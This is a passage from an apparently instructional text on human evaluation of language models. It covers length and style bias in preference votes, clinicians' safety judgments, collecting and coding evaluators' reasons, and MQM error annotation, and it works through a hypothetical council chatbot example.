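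However, the answer from the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. To separate length from quality, the researchers had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their earlier comparisons again. The excellent answer stayed the same, but the model wrote a new version of the weaker one that roughly reversed the difference in length. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 3,000.

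The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 26.7 points (95% interval 11.3 to 41.1). Yang, Chen and colleagues split the original lead into a part L that goes with length and a remainder Q:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Subtracting one equation from the other gives L = 0.133, and adding them gives Q = 0.070. About two-thirds of the lead was therefore associated with length, and at equal lengths the excellent answers would win 57% of the time. The estimate of Q is imprecise, with an interval of 0.7 to 13.2 percentage points.

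The calculation also assumes that the new versions differed from the old ones only in length. That is unlikely, because a model writing 3,000 words can include arguments that it left out of a 1,000-word version. The researchers acknowledge that the lawyers may have had good reason to prefer some of the longer versions. The lawyers in the original study also did not simply pick the longer text, or they would have chosen the higher level 99.3% of the time. They chose it about as often when the two answers differed by fewer than 340 words (64.0%) as when they differed by more than 960 (65.7%).

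The result still weakens the case for preferences over rubrics. A win rate of 57% at equal lengths is barely better than the rubric's 54.2%. The comparison is rough because the 300 judgments cover a small part of the data and the lawyers did not repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

### When longer answers lose

People don't always prefer longer answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used GPT-4o to rewrite answers so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Excluding ties and split votes, people chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time and the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. Reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and the one with more jargon 47.5%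 of the time. Evaluations that use such models can therefore favor longer answers when careful readers would not.

The reward models gave the higher score to the version with more structured formatting, such as a numbered list, in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. In a sample of the human choices used to train the reward models, when only one of the two answers had a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time.

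The length pairs came from asking GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else, so the added words were mostly padding. In the legal study, the longer answers probably contained more information, which would explain why the lawyers often chose the longer text while the readers in this experiment usually didn't. The readers also had to explain each choice in writing, which may have made them read more carefully than usual.

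In ordinary use, longer answers tend to win. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers votes by chat service users, who occasionally compared two anonymous answers during their conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The answers also differed in content, so the figures don't show how much of the advantage came from length.

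### Doctors' preferences and patients' safety

Evaluators should prefer the safer of two medical answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) examined 26,804 choices between answers from 13 language models. More than 700 clinicians in over 28 countries made the choices without knowing which model wrote each answer. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, with negative scores for answers that could mislead or harm.

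In about 5,168 of the comparisons, the clinician who made the choice had also scored both answers:

| The chosen answer's score, compared with the rejected one's | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Higher | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues combine the last two rows. They conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, because the preferred answer was no safer than the other in 46% of choices and no more accurate in 39%. But most of these were ties, and a clinician who considers two answers equally safe has to choose on other grounds. Clinicians gave the two answers different safety scores in 58.0% of choices, and they preferred the safer answer in 93% of those. When the accuracy scores differed, they preferred the more accurate answer 97% of the time. The halo effect may exaggerate this agreement, but even so, these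 figures don't support the paper's title.

A ranking built from such choices can still hide a few harmful answers, because many wins for clarity can outweigh them. The most preferred model received negative harmlessness scores 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the second-ranked model. This does not establish that it was less safe, because clinicians tested the models on different cases, some much harder than others.

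Elhassan and colleagues also compared how well different features predicted the choices. Harmlessness and accuracy together scored 0.551, where 0 means no better than guessing. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588, and the researchers say these "surface" features outweigh safety. The difference is small, and completeness is hardly a surface feature in medicine, where an answer that omits a warning sign can be dangerous. Because the three features were grouped, the result also doesn't show how much length contributed.

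### Style and speed in public votes

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a voting site, much like Chatbot Arena, that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its data was in French.

Termignon and colleagues warn that visitors may prefer an answer because it is longer, more confident or more conversational, or has more emojis, even when its information is no better. They also suggest that a fast response may seem more fluent or reliable, and that some visitors may vote without reading both answers properly. They did not measure these possible biases. The site asks visitors for no personal details, so nobody can check whether particular groups are more easily swayed.

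Scale AI estimated the effect of speed and found that, after adjusting for length and formatting, users tended to prefer the slower answer. The company suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, but the slower answer may also be better because the model used more computation to produce it. Delaying some answers at random would help to distinguish these explanations. A site that only wants to remove the effect of speed can hide both answers until both are complete.

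### Four remedies in one example

Suppose the council that is closing the swimming pool wants a system to answer residents' questions about it. Residents compare 1,000 pairs of answers from systems C and D. D usually writes more:

| | Comparisons | D's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| D's answer is twice as long | 800 | 65% |
| C's answer is twice as long | 200 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 60% |

D has a clear lead, but each system does better when it writes the longer answer.

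The most direct remedy is to match the lengths. The council can repeat the test and ask both systems for about 150 words. That removes most of the difference in length, but it tests the systems under a limit that may not apply in actual use. If the lengths in a study varied more, the council could instead keep only the pairs of similar length, but these may come mostly from simple questions that need only a sentence to answer.

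Style control uses all the data. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced it to that leaderboard in August 2024. They added terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model, which otherwise predicts each vote from the two systems' strengths alone. With length as the only extra term, the model for the council's data is:

log-odds that D wins = (β_D − β_C) + γz

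z = (length of D's answer − length of C's) / (sum of the two lengths)

Here γ is the effect of length. Dividing by the sum makes a 20-token difference count for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but for very little between answers of 500 and 520.

When D's answer is twice as long, z is 1/3, and when C's is, z is −1/3. The log-odds for win rates of 65% and 40% are 0.62 and −0.41, so:

0.62 = (β_D − β_C) + γ/3

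−0.41 = (β_D − β_C) − γ/3

Adding the equations and halving the result gives β_D − β_C = 0.11, which corresponds to a win rate of 53%. D's lead shrinks from 70 Elo points to about 19. The 95% interval for the adjusted win rate is about 49% to 57%, so D may have no advantage at equal lengths. The estimate also depends on the model's assumption about how length affects votes, because none of the 1,000 pairs had equal lengths.

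Li and colleagues adjusted Chatbot Arena's rankings for length, headers, bold text and lists, and found that length mattered most. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. When Scale AI adjusted its own ranking for length alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from fifth to tenth. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

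The council can also ask about one criterion at a time, such as which answer is more accurate, more complete or easier to follow. A resident can then prefer D's layout without giving it credit for accuracy. But in Hosking's study, people who had just checked a text for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. If the council wants residents' unprompted preference, it should ask for that before the specific questions, or ask different people.

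However, a specific question only helps if evaluators can answer it. Hosking's crowdworkers missed most factual errors even when asked about them directly. The council should therefore show evaluators the official closing date, opening hours and prices next to the answers. If they then find a mistake in 12% of D's answers and 5% of C's, the council can weigh that difference against D's popularity.

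Evaluators with the facts in front of them have less reason to trust a confident tone, but none of these studies tested whether supplying sources removes the tone's effect. Where mistakes would be serious, the council could pay for full error annotation, as Thomson and Reiter did for basketball reports. Adjusting the votes for tone couldn't replace annotation, because it wouldn't show which confident statements were false.

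### When length is part of the quality

D's longer answers may tell residents where else they can swim and how to get a refund on a season ticket. If residents choose D for this information, the unadjusted 60% is the better measure of which system serves them well. Style control would then have removed the effect of something they rightly value, because the regression attributes to length the effects of whatever usually comes with it, including useful content.

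Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A step-by-step explanation, for example, can make an answer both longer and better. Arena makes the same point about its adjustment for emotional tone, since positive answers may also tend to be good ones. Yang, Chen and colleagues note that quality in law often depends on dealing with unusual cases, which takes space. A numbered list can likewise make instructions easier to follow. Adjusting for loading time is even riskier. When Scale AI did so, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering fell from second to seventh. If the additional reasoning improved its answers, the adjustment penalised the model for it.

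The council can find out more by rewriting some of the answers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. It could shorten 100 of D's answers, have someone check that no facts were lost, and ask residents to choose between the two versions. If residents prefer the shorter versions, D probably wins because of what its answers say, and the adjusted 53% is too low. If they prefer the originals, which contain no more facts, they are voting for length itself.

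Which figure the council needs also depends on how it will use the systems. If it will use them unchanged, the unadjusted win rate shows which one residents prefer. If it plans to limit answers to 150 words, it needs a comparison at that length, because D may lose most of its advantage. There is no harm in publishing both figures.

This objection is much weaker for a confident tone. Residents may reasonably find a plain statement more pleasant to read than a hedged one, but they gain nothing from overlooking a wrong closing date.

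## Asking evaluators for their reasons

The council can find out why residents prefer system D's answers by rewriting some of the answers and running the test again, or by asking the residents. A free-text justification may be only a sentence long, and it can reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about. Researchers seem to collect such reasons rarely, although the surveys are a poor measure of how often they do.

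### How often researchers ask

In the 2018 papers that van der Lee and colleagues reviewed, 14 used five-point scales, 10 used preferences and one used free-text comments. Judging by their percentages, about 50 papers had a human evaluation, so about 2% of those used comments. That figure may be too low, because the count comes from a list of scale types and a researcher may not think of a comment box as a scale. A separate list of criteria includes "qualitative analysis" twice, and those evaluations may also have involved comments. The survey would also miss comments that researchers collected but did not report.

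Howcroft and colleagues classified 20 of their 478 evaluations, or 4%, as qualitative feedback. That category is broader than reasons for a judgment, since it could include general remarks about a system. But they assigned each evaluation only one form of response, so a rating followed by "Why?" probably counted as a rating. Each evaluation covered a single criterion, and the average paper contained nearly three, so the 20 may come from far fewer than 20 papers. The classification was also uncertain, since Krippendorff's alpha for the form of response was only 0.27 in the agreement test described earlier.

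The large surveys from 2026 don't provide a newer figure. Mei and colleagues had no category for written reasons when they recorded how evaluators answered. The "justification" they found in 52% of papers is the researchers' reasons for choosing their criteria, such as why they measured coherence. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. It grouped the details a paper could report under seven headings, including pay, agreement and quality control, and none of the headings concerns annotators' reasons.

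In *NLG Evaluation*, Reiter (2026) lists analysis of participants' comments among the qualitative methods NLG researchers already use, and considers focus groups and interviews rarer. He gives no percentages, so the best estimate is still a few per cent, which comes from papers published before 2020 and is probably too low.

### What experts and crowdworkers mention

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history. The experts compared pairs of answers to questions from two Reddit forums and explained each choice in a paragraph. Some pairs had two human-written answers, and others had one written by a person and one by GPT-3. The experts made 260 judgments on 140 pairs.

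The researchers then analysed 50 of the experts' justifications and 50 by crowdworkers from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that answered questions using web searches. They looked for nine aspects: factual accuracy, completeness, relevance, ease of understanding, structure, grammar, use of examples, specific detail and conciseness. For each justification, they noted which aspects it mentioned and which had decided the choice.

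Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 justifications and crowdworkers in 20. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for experts and six times for crowdworkers. Crowdworkers more often based their choice on conciseness or specific detail, which are easier to judge without knowing the subject. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups, but Xu and colleagues say nobody had evaluated it in earlier work on long answers.

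The difference in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between six and 12 could easily be. The comparison also doesn't isolate expertise. The experts' form asked them to compare the answers on a list of points, which included factual mistakes and whether each answer covered the whole question, but not conciseness or specific detail. WebGPT's crowdworkers could leave the explanation out, and theirs averaged 46 words, against 174 for the experts, so the experts had more room to mention different aspects. The two groups also judged answers to different questions, from different models, and the crowdworkers had source documents to check facts against. Experts probably notice more factual errors, but some of the gap may come from the form.

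The reasons explain more convincingly why experts disagreed with each other. In most fields, agreement between experts was only moderate (a kappa of 0.40 to 0.65). In one case, two physics experts compared explanations of how a loudspeaker can produce several frequencies at once. One explanation used colliding ocean waves as an analogy. The first expert rejected it because ocean waves and sound waves move differently, and the second chose it because it was easy to picture. The split vote alone looks like noise, but a developer who reads the reasons can see that the analogy helps beginners and needs a correction.

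Xu and colleagues go too far in concluding that an overall score for a long answer is not meaningful, because someone who has to pick one system still needs to know which one people prefer overall. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* usefully distinguishes selecting the best model from describing how good it is. Preferences can be enough to select a model, but evaluators' reasons help to describe its quality.

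### Why evaluators took a text for human writing

Reasons can also show why an evaluation failed. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) asked untrained evaluators whether a person or a machine had written a set of stories, news articles and recipes. The evaluators did no better than chance on texts by GPT-3.

The evaluators also explained their answers, often citing a text's form, such as its grammar, spelling or style, rather than its content. GPT-3 already wrote grammatical English, so these features were not much help in telling its text from a person's. The reasons often contradicted each other. For example, one reader may think a spelling mistake came from a careless person, while another may think it came from a faulty program.

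The explanations showed the researchers what to correct, while the accuracy figures alone would have shown only that people were guessing badly. The researchers tried three kinds of short training: detailed instructions, annotated examples, and pairs of human and machine texts. Accuracy rose to 55% at best, and the improvement was not significant across the three kinds of text. A few minutes of training may therefore not be enough, even when researchers know what evaluators overlook.

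### Wording the question

Evaluators asked to "explain your choice" often write answers like "A is better." A more specific question is "What in these two texts made you choose this one? Quote the words that mattered most." The quotation makes the comment easier to check and discourages evaluators from giving reasons that would fit any pair.

Evaluators give fuller answers when they have a list of points to consider, like the one Xu and colleagues gave their experts. But the list also influences what they say, so the number who mention accuracy no longer shows how many would have thought of it themselves. A team that wants both fuller answers and unprompted ones can ask the open question first and show the list on the next screen.

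*From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on students' comments about teaching, recommends analysing written answers together with the question that prompted them. Some of the negative or positive tone may come from the question. Even satisfied readers will complain when asked "What could be better?", so a team can't compare those comments with answers to "What did you like?"

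The team also has to decide whether to require a reason. If reasons are optional, most comments may come from people with strong opinions or plenty of time. If they're compulsory, evaluators who chose almost at random have to invent one. A good compromise is to require a reason for a random sample of items and allow "I had no clear reason" as an answer. The form should record the choice before the comment box appears, so that evaluators don't switch to whichever text is easier to defend.

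### Turning comments into counts

To count reasons, researchers need a coding scheme, a list of categories with a definition and an example for each. They can build one as follows:

1. Two researchers read about 30 comments and draft the categories.
2. Each applies the draft to a new batch without seeing the other's decisions.
3. They discuss every difference, then merge, split or redefine categories.
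4. They repeat this until new batches stop causing changes.

Mei and colleagues developed the questions for their survey in much the same way. In each of four rounds, two researchers applied a draft to five papers, resolved their disagreements and revised the draft.

The coding scheme should distinguish the reasons an evaluator mentions from the reason that decided the choice. For example, the comment "A has the wrong date, but B was so badly written that I chose A" mentions accuracy, but style decided the choice. Coders should not know which system wrote which text, because they may interpret vague comments in favour of a system they built.

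Two people should then code a fresh sample independently, and the paper should report their agreement for each category. Suppose they both code 40 comments for whether a factual error decided the choice. Both say yes for 14 comments and no for 20, and each says yes for three where the other says no. Raw agreement is 34 out of 40, or 85%, and Cohen's kappa is about 0.69. If the kappa for "style" were 0.2, that category's definition would need more work before anyone relied on its count.

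If two coders read the same comment differently, the coding scheme or the comment is unclear, but evaluators who give different reasons may have found different problems. Van der Lee and colleagues point out that variety among evaluators can be very informative when a study aims to find problems in a text.

### A tie with two causes

Suppose the council tests two more systems, E and F, on 100 questions from residents, with one resident judging each pair. Each system wins 50 times. The council asks what decided each choice, and two coders sort the answers:

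| Deciding reason | When E lost | When F lost |
|---|---:|---:|
| The losing answer had a wrong fact | 34 | 5 |
| The losing answer was awkward or long-winded | 4 | 32 |
| The losing answer left something out | 6 | 7 |
| Other or unclear | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

The win rates give no reason to choose either system, but the comments do. E loses mostly because of wrong dates and prices, and F because its answers are tiresome to read. A resident who reads a tiresome answer still learns when the pool closes, so the council should prefer F. The comments also help the developers, since F may need only an instruction to write shorter answers, while E needs a reliable way to look up facts.

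However, the council can't work out E's error rate from the 34 comments. A resident who chose E's answer had little reason to mention a mistake in it, and some residents won't have noticed one. If the council needs the rate, someone has to check every answer against the facts.

### What reasons cost

The team doesn't need a reason for every choice. If each reason adds a minute to a judgment, then at $15 an hour, collecting reasons for all 780 comparisons needed to detect a 55% win rate would add $195. Coding them at one minute each would take a researcher 13 hours. Reasons for a random 150 comparisons would cost $37.50 and take two and a half hours to code, and would be enough to estimate each reason's share to within about eight percentage points. Double-coding part of the sample would add a little more time.

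Detailed reasons from experts cost far more. Xu and colleagues paid experts $3.25 per question. The experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each one, so they earned only $6.50 to $13 an hour. At $15 an hour, each judgment would have cost $3.75 to $7.50. Recruitment was also slow, and only 13 of the 35 candidates in a paid pilot both qualified and wanted to continue.

Crowdworkers may also have a chatbot write their reasons. Asking for quotations from the text doesn't prevent this, since a chatbot can quote too.

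### Whether the stated reason is the real one

People can be wrong about why they chose something. In an experiment reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as the reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. An evaluator who prefers an answer because it is longer may likewise sincerely say that they chose it for its accuracy.

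Evaluators who explain a choice after making it may give a respectable reason rather than the real one. Such rationalisations would exaggerate the importance of qualities that people think they ought to value, such as accuracy, and hide the effects of length, position or a confident tone.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the comments were too generic to describe any particular text. They removed the letters A and B from each comment and had a language model, T5, fill them in using the two answers. The largest version got 76% right on the experts' comments. When the researchers swapped the two answers, its accuracy fell to 28%, and with unrelated answers it was 47%. For the crowdworkers' comments, the figures were 65%, 40% and 54%. Most comments therefore weren't too generic. They contained details that pointed to one answer or the other, and the experts' comments did so more clearly. But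 a rationalisation can be specific too, so the test doesn't show that these details caused the evaluators' choices.

A better check is to change what people complained about. The council could correct the wrong facts in 50 of E's answers, leave everything else alone, and have new residents compare them with F's. If E wins much more often than it did before the corrections, accuracy affected the choices. If its results don't change, the original residents may have mentioned the errors just to give a reason.

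Evaluators' reasons are more trustworthy as reports of problems in a text than as explanations of their choices. For example, the comment "The article says March" identifies a mistake that anyone can verify, whether or not that mistake decided the evaluator's choice.

### Marking errors with MQM

Error annotation makes this kind of report systematic. In the best-known scheme for translation, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the annotator highlights an error, chooses a category such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, often with a subcategory such as omission or grammar, and decides how serious the error is.

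In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues applied MQM to the best WMT 2020 systems for English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translation. Professional translators saw whole documents and marked up to five errors in each segment, usually a sentence. Each minor error added 1 point to the segment's penalty and each major error added 5. A minor punctuation error added only 0.1, and a segment too garbled to count as a translation received 25. A system's score is its average penalty per segment, so lower is better.

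Crowdworkers had already rated these translations for WMT. The professionals' annotations produced a substantially different ranking, with human translations clearly ahead of the machines. Some automatic metrics even matched the professionals' ranking better than the crowdworkers did. A team relying on the crowdworkers' scores could have concluded that machines had caught up with human translators when they had not. (By 2024, WMT's error annotations did put the best systems ahead of the human reference.)

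The annotators' greater expertise explains part of the difference between the MQM results and the crowdworkers' ratings. Freitag and colleagues also had professionals give plain scores, and these agreed with the MQM ranking better than the crowdworkers' ratings did. The study treats MQM as the correct answer, which is reasonable for careful work by professionals but means that the study can't reveal faults in MQM itself.

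The weights are one possible fault. Suppose annotators check 100 answers each from E and F:

| | Major accuracy errors | Minor style errors | Average penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| E | 40 | 20 | 2.2 |
| F | 6 | 90 | 1.2 |

F is better with a weight of 5 for major errors. With a weight of w, E's total penalty is 40w + 20 and F's is 6w + 90, which are equal when w = 70/34, or about 2.1. F is therefore better as long as a major error counts for more than about twice as much as a minor one. Most people would agree that a wrong closing date should count for that much. If the two systems were closer, the choice of weights could decide the result, so a paper should report the number of errors of each type and severity as well as the score.

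Unlike residents' comments, these counts estimate how often each system makes mistakes, because the annotators check every answer. But a list of errors leaves out what a text does well. MQM has nowhere to record that an evaluator chose an answer for its helpful example, though the evaluator could write that in a comment. The categories also have to suit the task. A translation scheme has no label for an answer that accepts a false assumption in the question, which is one of the points on Xu's form. Reading free-text comments first is a good way to find out which categories a new scheme needs.

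### The faster version

MQM requires trained annotators and is slow, partly because they have to choose among many categories. Error span annotation, which WMT adopted for its main evaluation in 2024, drops the categories and keeps only the minor and major marks and an overall score. *Error Span Annotation* compares the two methods on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and a person. The simpler method was faster and cheaper, gave results of similar quality, and did not need MQM specialists.

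The missing categories may not matter for ranking systems, but a developer loses more without them. If annotators highlighted errors in the council's two systems this way, F would have many minor marks and E many major ones, but the marks alone wouldn't show that E's major errors were factual. Someone could sort a sample of the highlighted passages afterwards, which is still quicker than choosing a category for every error during annotation.

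Reiter notes a wider shift, now that most texts are fluent, from rating scales towards having knowledgeable people annotate specific problems. Error annotation works better when a team knows which errors matter and can find people who can spot them. Comments are more useful when the kind of text is unfamiliar or the evaluation is partly about readers' tastes.

### Guessing the reasons from the ratings

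Most existing datasets contain ratings without reasons. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (*Through the Judge's Eyes*, 2025) tried to supply the missing reasons using language models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They gave a model a text and the original rating instructions, and had it produce 16 chains of reasoning, each ending in a rating. They kept the first chain whose rating matched the human one and discarded the rest.

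They used these inferred reasons to train small LLM judges on stories, student essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot replies. To measure how well the judges matched people, they used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of scores put every pair of texts in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The average tau was 0.20 without training and 0.28 after training on the inferred reasons. Training on the human ratings alone gave 0.19.

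They also had a model summarise the inferred reasons into more detailed rating instructions. The original instructions for story complexity, for example, described a 2 as "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements". Under the new ones, the judge was to consider whether the characters, events, plot and themes were developed and connected. With the revised instructions, the average tau for four larger models rose from 0.32 to 0.36, and the models agreed with each other slightly more.

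The inferred reasons are therefore useful for building judges, but they may not be the evaluators' own reasons. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether they are, because the datasets contain no human reasons to compare them with. The judges trained on ratings alone may also have done worse simply because they learned to answer without reasoning. A fairer comparison would train another judge on chains of reasoning that the researchers had not matched to human ratings.

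Matching the rating is also a weak test of a reason. On a five-point scale, a program that chose ratings at random would have a 97% chance of matching the human rating at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁶). Models don't guess at random, but they can still reach the same rating for different reasons. The evaluator who gave pool summary A a 4 for fluency found it rather dense. A model could give it a 4 because it objected to the word "citing", and the researchers would keep that explanation.

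The method is least informative when readers differ, which is when their reasons would help most. When a dataset had separate ratings from several people, Zhang and colleagues discarded texts on which the raters disagreed strongly and used the median rating for the rest. That removes cases like the ocean waves example, in which two people have good but opposite reasons. The median also may not reflect any one person's thinking. Training on the inferred reasons made the main judge worse at ranking stories by how engaging they are, a quality that depends heavily on the reader. Its tau fell from 0.28 to 0.05 with one model's reasoning and to 0.18 with another's. The researchers suspect they had too few good examples.

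Researchers could test the method on the data from Xu and colleagues. They could hide the experts' justifications and infer reasons from the choices alone. Coders could then sort the justifications and the inferred reasons into the same nine categories, without knowing which were which. If the inferred reasons matched the experts' deciding factor much more often than reasons taken from another pair of answers did, the method would be recovering real information about the experts' reasons.

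Zhang and colleagues also suggest showing evaluators several inferred reasons and asking them to pick the closest, which would be quicker than writing one. But people tend to be swayed by a model's suggestions, and an evaluator who had no clear reason might adopt the most persuasive one. Asking evaluators to write a short reason first would reduce that risk.
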